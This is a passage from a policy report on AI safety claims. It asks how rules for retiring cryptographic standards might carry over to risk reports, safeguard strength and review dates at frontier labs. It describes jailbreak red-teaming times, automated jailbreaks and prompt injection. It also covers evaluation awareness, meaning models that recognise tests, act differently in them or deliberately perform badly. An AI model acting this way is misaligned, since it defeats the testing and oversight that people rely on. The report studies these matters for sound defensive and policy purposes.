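Anthropic's Risk Reports assess its models together, and each report has a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. According to The Next Web, the August report came out on the 14th and covered the period to 15 July, so it just met the limit. If Anthropic keeps to its policy, the next report will appear by mid-February 2027. When the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

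Anthropic has loosened its testing interval before. In October 2024 it found it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic (2026) says it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Google DeepMind also moved away from fixed intervals. In its first framework, in 2024, it aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training.

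Anthropic's first policy also had something close to a security margin, called a "6x scaling buffer". The company aimed to detect a dangerous capability early enough that a model trained with up to six times as much effective computing power would still be below the threshold. It admitted in 2024 that its techniques could not predict this with confidence. It had used observations and rough predictions instead, and thought this posed little risk while capabilities grew smoothly.

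The thresholds also change. Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2 in May 2026, and the version of its policy that took effect in July was the ninth in less than three years. Two claims that a model is "below CB-2" may therefore use different definitions.

A rule that requires a new risk assessment only when capabilities advance can miss other changes, such as weaker safeguards in a model that is less capable overall. Anthropic wrote no new Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.8 because the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises this decision and notes that Opus 4.8 had become less robust against attacks while operating a computer. For Opus 5, Anthropic compared capabilities and also checked for new alignment problems, which is a better basis for carrying over an earlier assessment.

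#### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish its findings with every frontier release, so the publication schedule depends on product launches.

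OpenAI can also reopen a capability assessment before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the critical threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

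The company acted before the evidence was conclusive. It paused some work on Astra and required stronger security before that work could continue, according to The Free Press Journal. It also began rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds.

#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU Code requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for later increases in capability, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people may get around. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so each company must choose and justify its own.

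A company also has to submit a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Of the four sets of rules, this one comes closest to attaching expiry conditions to a safety claim.

The Code's examples of reasons to update a report include a serious incident with the same or a similar model, a material change in how people use the model, and findings that make earlier tests less valid. Events like the breaches during cybersecurity tests could call for an update even if the company had not released a new model.

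The six-month rule has exceptions, including one for a model that has not changed since the last report. That exception is risky on its own, because attackers may have found new methods since then. Companies must also update a report when its justification weakens, which should cover this case, but only if the company notices the problem. Outsiders may not see the expiry conditions, because the Code doesn't generally require companies to publish full Model Reports. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how its practices align with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI.

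#### Who checks the claims

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. Other reviews are mostly voluntary, although the trust that helps oversee the company can request one.

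METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and that the company could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic's policy sets stronger terms for a full review, letting reviewers publish anything except confidential information. METR expects different terms in future.

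METR (2026) also tested whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It had ten business days of access for its capability tests and used five tasks. In its card, Anthropic describes external findings as consistent with its conclusion that the model was below the threshold. METR's findings support that conclusion, but METR states that it did not intend its work to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

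### Dynamic safety cases

Regular reports can leave months between a change and the next assessment. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cărlan et al., December 2024) proposes a way to shorten this delay, adapting methods from other safety-critical industries, where engineers keep checking a system's safety case after it enters service.

The method has four main steps:

1. The developer divides the safety case into claims and links each one to its evidence and assumptions.
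2. It attaches measurable conditions to the claims. Such a condition, called a safety performance indicator, combines something the developer can monitor with an acceptable limit.
3. Software compares the limits with data from tests and operation. If a result crosses a limit, the software flags the claim and any others that depend on it.
4. People review the flagged part, then decide whether to revise the argument, add safeguards or restrict the model.

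For example, a developer might claim that biological-weapons classifiers screen all contractor traffic. The indicator could be the share of exchanges with no classifier result, with a limit of zero. If contractors started using a route without the classifiers, the system would flag the claim within a day or so, along with the overall risk rating that depends on it. Such an indicator might have caught Anthropic's eleven-month gap early, but only if the monitor also counted traffic that never reached the classifiers.

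The method works best for conditions that developers can name in advance and measure. It does not predict when a claim will fail, and an unexpected kind of behaviour might not cross any limit. An indicator can also stop being useful, for example if a model learns to behave differently when it recognises a test.

Cărlan and colleagues illustrated the idea with a safety case arguing that a model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues applied a similar approach to safeguards in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their hypothetical developer hires people to attack the safeguards, measures how much effort a successful jailbreak takes, and uses the result to estimate the risk of misuse. The developer repeats the measurement after release to keep tracking the risk. Both papers demonstrate a method on a hypothetical system, so they don't show how well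 it would work inside a company.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already has some of the structure of a deprecation scheme. It divides the misalignment argument into eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Four further claims support the view that severe, pervasive and still unknown misalignment is very unlikely. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

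A dynamic version would connect those possible failures to monitoring. The breaches during cybersecurity tests, for instance, might lead it to flag the claims about known misalignment and measures to contain harm. Under Anthropic's current policy, company experts draft each assessment, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it.

### How OpenAI retired a benchmark

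Some evidence loses value because the test behind it stops working. Axios reported that in August 2026 Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of automated research, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. For a similar reason, OpenAI had already stopped relying on a well-known test.

The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems in which a model has to change a program's code so that it passes automatic checks. OpenAI helped prepare the set in 2024 and used it as one measure of how well models could work autonomously, so the scores mattered for safety as well as marketing.

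In February 2026 OpenAI dropped the benchmark after an audit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, models had seen some of the problems during training, and some of the checks rejected correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty checks in at least 82 of them (59.4 percent), or about one-sixth of all the problems in the benchmark.

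A model that remembers a solution looks more capable than it is, while a faulty check makes it look less capable. The second error is more serious for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because developers may mistake a broken test for a limit of the model.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation about five months later, in July 2026. Developers who had followed OpenAI's advice had to look for another test, and anyone who had used either benchmark to support a safety claim had to check whether the claim still held without it.

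## Which deprecation practices could transfer to AI safety claims

Dynamic safety cases already resemble one part of deprecation, because they flag a claim when its evidence changes. In September 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explored with the NCSC how the rules for reporting software flaws could apply to AI safeguards. METR (2025) describes a developer's framework in which safety margins depend on how uncertain the risk estimate is. Nobody seems to have combined these parts into a full deprecation scheme for AI, so the account of how one might work, including the numerical example below, is this report's own analysis.

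### A status for each claim and use

A status for an AI safety claim would need to be as specific as NIST's, stating the model version, the safeguards in force, the type of access and the harm. A single status for a whole model could mislead. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads AISI's red team, whose members pose as attackers, reports that the team needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

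The exact version matters because developers keep training a model after they name it. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed a simulated attack on a company network that no model had completed before.

"Deprecated" is the hardest status to transfer, because it relies on the data owner to accept the risk. That could work for a claim that a model won't delete files on a customer's computers, because the customer would suffer the loss. But most victims of a biological attack would not be the AI company's customers, so a customer can't accept the risk for them. A public body would have to decide how long a deprecated claim may stay in use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes a related role for regulators, who could use safety cases to check whether developers meet safety requirements.

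### Review dates set from forecasts

The nearest AI equivalent of a key-length forecast is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gave roughly eight months as an upper bound on the time horizon's doubling time for cybersecurity tasks.

The estimate was soon out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

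Suppose a developer had used these trends in November 2025 to predict when models would reliably complete cyber tasks of about eight and a half hours (512 minutes). AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80 percent of the time on 16-minute tasks, so that length would have to double five times.

| Doubling time | Five doublings | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 40 months | March 2029 |
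| 4.7 months | 23.5 months | October 2027 |

By May 2026, Mythos Preview had succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts eight to 12 hours, and GPT-5.5 had done the same on five of them. A review date based on the first estimate would have come almost three years too late. Starting from a model twice as good as Sonnet 4.5 would have made that date only eight months earlier.

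The February estimate had looked stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. But a trend can fit past models closely and still miss the next one, and AISI warns that its curve "is not a future prediction". The institute also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

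Other measurements give different dates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, or 9.8 months since 2019. A developer free to choose among such figures could pick the one that gives the latest deadline.

Capabilities can also grow without a new model, much as a better attack lowers the strength of an unchanged cipher. After AISI improved the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, it reached the same success rate on cyber tasks with about 13 percent of the tokens.

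A forecast can therefore set the latest date for the next test, but it can't guarantee that the claim will hold until then. Some events should trigger a test sooner, above all the release of a more capable model. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a November 2026 letter in which AISI found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A claim about one model shouldn't carry over to a more capable one without new tests.

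### A measured cost of attack

For claims about safeguards, the closest equivalent to bits of security is the number of hours an expert needs to defeat the safeguards. AISI measures how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful requests. It compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took ten minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one. Davies adds that times for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. In 2026 his team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

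These figures show real progress, but they are small by cryptographic standards. A fortyfold increase in work adds a little over five bits of security. At an assumed fee of $200 an hour, seven hours cost $1,400, which falls between the budgets that Blaze and colleagues gave a hobbyist and a small business in 1996. An attacker's main obstacle is finding someone with the skill.

That obstacle may not last. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues that AI will end the protection cryptographic systems get from specialists having limited time to study them. AI safeguards depend on the same limit. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software carries out most of an attack, reports of the expert hours needed must also include the computing cost and the number of requests.

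Davies himself calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". One problem is that it mixes the time needed to discover an attack with the time needed to repeat it. The ten-minute result used a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour one required a new jailbreak. Once somebody shares the new jailbreak, others may need only minutes to use it, until the developer blocks it. Logjam also required slow preparation, followed by quick attacks on each connection. A useful measurement would include both times and the testers' skill and access.

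Outsiders also need access to the model to measure anything. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to demand access and relies on the companies' goodwill. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that both companies would deny AISI access to new models. If that happened regularly, buyers would have to rely on the developers' own figures.

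### Published reports of failed attacks

Confidence in AES comes from decades of failed attacks. AISI can't offer similar evidence for AI safeguards, because by the time of its 2025 report it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Developers can still claim that most attackers fail within a certain time, though they can't credibly claim that their safeguards are unbreakable. To support that claim about time, they need to publish how many people tried to break the safeguards and how long each worked, including those who failed.

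Suppose n testers work separately for ten hours each and all fail. If each had a chance p of succeeding, the probability that all would fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest chance of success that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Testers who all failed | Chance of success that the result can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
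| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Three failed attempts by experts are weak evidence of safety. Even after 59 failures, an equally skilled attacker could still have a 5 percent chance of succeeding. This calculation assumes that the testers have independent ideas, which colleagues in one company often don't.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts against 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. This ratio doesn't show how much effort an attack takes, because an attempt could be a single message or a week of work.

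The Cryptography Incident Review Group has asked AI labs to report their unsuccessful attacks on cryptographic systems. This practice could extend to unsuccessful attacks on AI safeguards, but details of the methods could help attackers. Testers could publish how much effort they spent and the results, and give the methods only to the developer and an outside reviewer.

### Who could refuse a model

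In AI, the browser makers' role must go to someone who doesn't control the safety claim and can refuse the model when the claim fails.

| Candidate | Possible refusal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts | Stop offering a model version to customers | They earn money from the model, and developers can still offer it directly |
| Large buyers | Stop buying or using the model | Other customers can still misuse it |
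| Auditors | Withhold or withdraw approval | Approval matters only if hosts, buyers or the law require it |

Cloud hosts are the closest equivalent to browser makers. There are only a few large ones, and their software could check a model's published status before running it, as browsers check certificates. But a host that was alone in refusing to run a model would lose customers to its competitors, the same problem that CAs had with SHA-1. Some of the largest hosts have also invested in AI developers or make models themselves.

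Raconteur advises companies in regulated industries to test models themselves instead of trusting the supplier. A bank can do this for risks to its own data, but it can do much less about biological misuse, because refusing a model doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Governments have a stronger reason to refuse, since they are large customers and are also responsible for public safety. They could buy only models with a current status, as US agencies buy only validated cryptographic modules.

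Auditors could supply the measurements, but they would have to agree on the tests. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that the British and American institutes use different methods. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed in November 2026 that independent experts be able to check how developers manage risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises details of new international standards from AISI before the next G20 meeting. Common tests would let hosts and government buyers refuse a model on the same evidence, so neither would have to act alone.

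### A prepared fallback

An AI company that withdraws a model needs to offer a replacement, or customers will press for an extension. Certificate authorities had SHA-256 to offer when they stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates.

The previous model is an obvious fallback but may have weaker safeguards. In AISI's comparison, testers defeated the earlier system's safeguards about 40 times faster than the later one's. The institute also found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so differences in capability account for about a tenth of the variation). It attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them. An older model might be less dangerous once an attacker gets past its safeguards, but it needs its own status before anyone relies on it.

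A developer could instead keep the current model and block all advanced biology questions, or answer them only for researchers whose identity it has verified. Either restriction would inconvenience legitimate users, but the developer could introduce it quickly. The developer should regularly run the restricted version for some real customers, following Housley's advice on fallback algorithms. The restriction also shouldn't depend on the classifier that has just failed.

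### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that expert attackers with ordinary user access need at least ten hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The developer chose ten hours because its monitoring can usually identify and block such an attacker within that time. The fastest team of outside testers succeeds after 40 hours. These numbers are invented, and 40 hours is far more than the figures AISI and Davies have given.

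The margin is a factor of four, so attack time would have to halve twice before the claim failed. No published trend seems to show how quickly attack times fall, so the developer uses AISI's 4.7-month figure for cyber capabilities as a rough guess. At that rate, two halvings would take 9.4 months. If the tests finished on 1 January 2027, the claim would fail in mid-October.

Models have already improved faster than that figure implies, so the developer sets the review for 1 April. The claim would fail by then only if attack time halved every six weeks, about three times as fast as assumed. The developer also agrees to an immediate review if someone reports an attack that takes less than 20 hours, if the model or its safeguards change, or if some traffic turns out to have bypassed the classifiers.

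| Status | Fastest known attack | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 20 hours or more | General release |
| Deprecated | At least 10 but under 20 hours, or an overdue review | Existing customers only, for up to 30 days |
| Disallowed | Under 10 hours | No general access |

The claim starts as acceptable and could then lose its status as follows:

1. On 10 February, a researcher privately reports an attack that took 15 hours. The developer passes the report to the outside testers, who repeat the attack and confirm the figure.
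2. The testers change the status to deprecated. The developer and the cloud hosts stop accepting new customers for this version, and the developer starts work on better classifiers. A regulator has set the 30-day limit in advance, so the developer can't extend it.
3. On 1 March, the testers find that a program can do most of the work, which reduces the expert's time to two hours. They change the status to disallowed.
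4. The developer moves everyone to the version that blocks advanced biology questions. Cloud hosts refuse to run the unrestricted version, and government buyers stop using it.
5. The developer finishes the new classifiers and asks for another round of tests. If they go well, it can publish a new claim with its own margin and review date.

The ten-hour claim is still true during the second step, so the margin gives the developer time to prepare while the safeguards still provide enough protection. If the first known attack takes only two hours, the developer loses that time because the claim goes straight from acceptable to disallowed.

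The last step has no equivalent for MD5, which nobody can repair. A developer can change the safeguards of a model on its own servers within days, so a deprecated status might last only weeks. After a repair, the testers would need to check that the old attack no longer works and look for new ones. Davies says his team has found more sophisticated attacks each time developers improved their defences.

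### Legacy use for released models

NIST limits legacy use to existing data. For AI, the closest equivalent is work a model has already produced. Suppose a company used a model to write software, and the claim that the model doesn't insert hidden flaws is later disallowed. The company could keep the software but would have to review it as if an unknown programmer had written it, the same caution Barker and Roginsky recommend for old data. The company would also need records of which model version wrote which code.

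Running an old model to produce new work is different, because each answer can cause new harm. A developer might still allow it for a few verified customers, such as researchers who need to repeat an earlier experiment. NIST would probably call this an exception rather than legacy use.

These practices are much harder to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. AISI explains that users can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off separate monitoring, and that the developer can't fix jailbreaks in copies it doesn't host. A disallowed status could still lead cloud companies to stop offering the model, but anyone with a copy could keep running it.

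Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model has less harmful knowledge. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it. A safety claim about an open-weight model therefore has to account for attackers who retrain it and hold for as long as the model is useful to them.

Open models also limit what deprecating a closed one can achieve. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Withdrawing a closed model because of its cyber capabilities may therefore delay attackers by only a few months, and defenders would have to fix their systems in that time.

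## Where AI safety claims differ from cryptographic claims

A status scheme for AI safety claims works only if testers can agree on when an attack has succeeded and their results apply to the model people use. Cryptographers can usually assume both.

### What counts as a break

Anyone can check the 2017 SHA-1 collision by comparing the SHA-1 hashes of the two PDFs, without having to decide whether the collision did any harm.

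In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about AI misuse can't be answered by examining the model alone. They explain that harm usually depends on what someone does with a model's output, and the model doesn't have that information. A phishing email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline, because the harmful part is on the website it links to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, most of the questions someone would ask while making a biological weapon concern ordinary bioengineering.

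Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but removed that example after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person consented.

Testers may disagree about whether an attack worked, even when the output looks dangerous. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A developer whose filter resembles the judge can also get a nearly perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same things. People without expert knowledge have trouble too, for example in deciding whether bomb instructions would work.

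A narrower claim avoids some of these problems. Cryptographic claims also depend on context, since "AES is secure" means little without the attacker's goal and access. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, warn that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible to disprove or trivially easy to disprove. Researchers who study image classifiers therefore often limit the attacker to small changes. An altered image x′ counts as an attack if the classifier mislabels it and

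D(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where D measures how far x′ is from the original image x, and ε is a small limit. Anyone can check this. Carlini and colleagues admit that the rule doesn't match real threats well. A classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, but one that passes may still be unsafe.

Some claims about language models can be as precise as cryptographic ones. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Testers can check directly whether the model then sent an unauthorised email. A claim about how many hours a jailbreak takes is harder to check, but testers can agree beforehand on the requests and on what a full answer must contain. Experts must still judge whether those answers would help anyone build a weapon. A status can therefore track the strength of a safeguard more reliably than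 the harm it prevents. The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* makes a similar point, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recall that the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Governments have agreed on no comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have instead set their own thresholds and borrowed terms such as "safety case" without adopting the standards behind them. An "acceptable" status for AI would invite the same criticism if developers set the limits. NIST also had to choose its 112-bit minimum, but NIST is a public agency.

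### Small costs and exponential gains

Adding one bit to a cryptographic key doubles the work of a brute-force search and adds almost no work for the user, and nobody has found an AI safeguard with this property.

Nicholas Carlini, who later co-wrote the 2026 attack on AES, illustrated the gap in the slides for his talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019). The slides compare an attack's chance of success in three fields. He credits the comparison to David Evans of the University of Virginia, who presented a version of it in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018). The figures are rough illustrations, not measurements. The last column shows how many independent tries would give an attacker an even chance of breaking a good defence.

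| Field | Attack's chance against a good defence | Chance at which people call it broken | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^−128 | 2^−127 | 2.4 × 10^38 |
| Computer systems | 2^−32 | 2^−20 | 3 billion |
| Machine learning | 2^−1 | 2^0 (certain success) | 1 |

Cryptographers call a cipher broken when an attacker's negligible chance of success doubles, while machine-learning researchers may call a defence good if half of the attacks fail. In *The Adversarial Mind*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini said that image classifiers trained to resist attacks usually withstand 50 to 70 percent of them. But an attacker can try again, and if each try has an independent 30 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of four works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent.

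Language models are harder to defend than image classifiers. Users can type anything, so researchers have no natural equivalent of the limit ε. Without a formal definition of harm, they also can't prove that a defence works. Rando and colleagues find that developers instead train models on known attacks and add filters. Newer models may resist the average attack better, but most still produce harmful answers under the best attacks.

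Older defences have a poor record. Carlini and others re-examined 13 defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and broke seven, although testing took up about half of most of the papers. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), Carlini said AES was "basically perfect" within six years, whereas undergraduates were still breaking new machine-learning defences after more than six. Carlini is an author of most of this work, including the paper with Rando, so these opinions are not independent, though the broken defences are easier to verify than his general pessimism.

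Ciphers also have simpler requirements than AI models. Carlini said in the interview that a cipher only has to resist attack, while a model has to be useful first. A model that refuses every request is safe, but it doesn't meet that first requirement.

The most promising answer is to combine several safeguards, much as a cipher combines several rounds. As an invented example, suppose that each of five filters misses 10 percent of attacks and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests. If the filters make their mistakes independently, only one attack in 100,000 gets past all five, and users lose 4.9 percent of their harmless requests. Attacks would become exponentially less likely to succeed as filters were added, by a factor of ten each time, while each new filter would block only about 1 percent more harmless requests.

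The calculation fails if the filters share a weakness. If 1 percent of attacks exploit a flaw common to all of them, at least one attack in 100 gets through, no matter how many filters the developer adds. Attackers look for such flaws. In cryptography, a slide attack similarly exploits identical rounds in a cipher.

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, described a small experiment on a toy task with more encouraging results. Researchers placed detectors inside a model to catch it writing database queries. Attackers evaded a single detector with little loss in the quality of the queries. When every layer of the model had a detector, attackers could still evade them all, but the resulting queries were bad.

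### The empirical side of cryptography

AES is one of the strongest parts of cryptography, so it is a high standard for AI safeguards. Confidence in AES rests mainly on decades of failed attacks, although Evans's slides list proofs as "required" in cryptography. The lack of a proof therefore doesn't by itself separate AI from cryptography. Carlini said in the interview that repeatedly breaking and improving designs might eventually produce robust AI models too, though he is sceptical.

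Complete products are also much weaker than the algorithms they use. Heartbleed and FREAK both involved software bugs, which a security level such as 128 bits doesn't account for.

An AI service, with its filters, user accounts and monitoring, is more like one of these products than like a cipher. The middle row of Carlini's table is therefore probably a fairer standard, though AI services are still far from meeting its figure of one in four billion. Anthropic left contractor chats unfiltered for eleven months, an oversight similar to Microsoft's before Flame. Both companies missed a route their safeguards should have covered. Inventories and product testing can find such gaps without an exact measure of security, so these parts of deprecation should transfer to AI more easily than bit counts.

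### Secret models that keep changing

AES has stayed the same since NIST chose it, so a failed attack from 2005 still counts as evidence of its security today. AI models don't last long enough to build up a similar record of failed attacks. In 2026, Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Opus 5 on 24 July.

Models with the same rating can also differ in risk. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Sonnet 5 "very low", but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Tests of an old model remain useful when a new one has the same safeguards, because attackers reuse their methods too, but those tests can't show what the new model will do.

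Hosted models may change without a new name. Rando and colleagues note that companies often don't report updates, so researchers may not know which version they tested or whether their results still hold. Companies also keep details of their safeguards secret, which can reduce misuse but prevents outsiders from testing the safeguards thoroughly.

Cryptographers accept secret keys but not secret designs. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a defender's secret should be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. An encryption key normally meets both conditions, but a filter's design often meets neither. Attackers can learn about the design by seeing which requests the filter blocks, and training a new filter takes far longer than generating a key.

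AI developers don't fully understand their models. Every step of AES has a known purpose, but nobody can read a large model's behaviour from its parameters. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that large computer programs are also hard to interpret, and that security engineers have learned to work with them. This argument is reasonable for filters and access controls, which engineers can test one by one. It is weaker for claims about how a model will behave in untested situations.

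Developers could remove some of these obstacles by labelling every change and keeping a fixed version available to outside testers. The choice of testers also matters. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that the card's evaluators were mostly models from the same family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Cryptographers reduce this risk by letting rivals attack a design.

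### Models that recognise tests

A cipher gives the same output for the same key and message, whether a laboratory or a bank runs it, but a language model may respond differently if something in the conversation suggests a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about where the transcript came from. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated the probability that a random test transcript would score higher than a random real one, which would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

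The result depends partly on the choice of transcripts. Every model rated conversations by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those by other models, and Li and colleagues had to correct for such differences. They also measured only what models can recognise when asked, not whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adjusting the model's internal activity. In some cases the model then became more likely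 to misbehave. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which mentioning a test had little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. Counting these mentions can also miss many cases of awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. An encryption device could also be rigged to pass a laboratory test and leak keys later, but someone would have to do that deliberately, whereas a model can learn during training to behave differently in tests than in use without anyone intending it.

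Researchers have made some progress on a remedy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a model that researchers trained to behave differently in tests. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. The researchers also knew what difference to look for because they had trained the model to show it.

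Evaluation awareness matters most for claims about a model's own behaviour. It can also undermine a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, if the model deliberately performs badly. It probably matters least for claims about how long it takes to find a jailbreak, because a tester and a real attacker can send the same requests.

### Failure without a successor

Cryptographic transitions have often taken ten years or more, but AI safety claims can weaken within weeks, as Anthropic's "very low" rating for misalignment risk did in the summer of 2026. A notice period of several years would be useless for such claims.

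A failed AI claim may also have no replacement. SHA-256 could replace SHA-1, but if testers find that a model can help someone make a weapon, another test won't restore the claim that it can't. Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, a method called unlearning. Rando and colleagues report that a model may stop giving the information but still retain it, so an attacker can sometimes recover it.

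The developer can replace the failed claim with a different kind of claim, such as that safeguards will prevent people from using the capability. That claim depends on methods with a long record of failure. In the 2025 interview, Carlini's median prediction was that models would remain about as vulnerable as they were then.

He therefore suggested building systems that limit the damage when a model fails. For example, if a model operates a web browser for a user, ordinary software outside the model could stop it from typing into any field marked as a password box, even if an attacker had tricked the model into trying. This barrier would fail on a website with an unmarked password box, but engineers could build it before it was needed and test it much more easily than the model's judgement. It would not prevent a model from revealing dangerous knowledge, because the harm in that case comes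 from the answer itself.

Cryptographic algorithms can also fail suddenly, as SIKE did, but SIKE was still a candidate for standardization when it failed. AI developers usually make safety claims about products that are already in use or about to be released.

### Hosted and released models

Companies that run their own models can change the safeguards, or withdraw a model, for all users at once. This gives them a large advantage over the people who removed SHA-1 from the web, who had to wait for millions of website owners to install new certificates.

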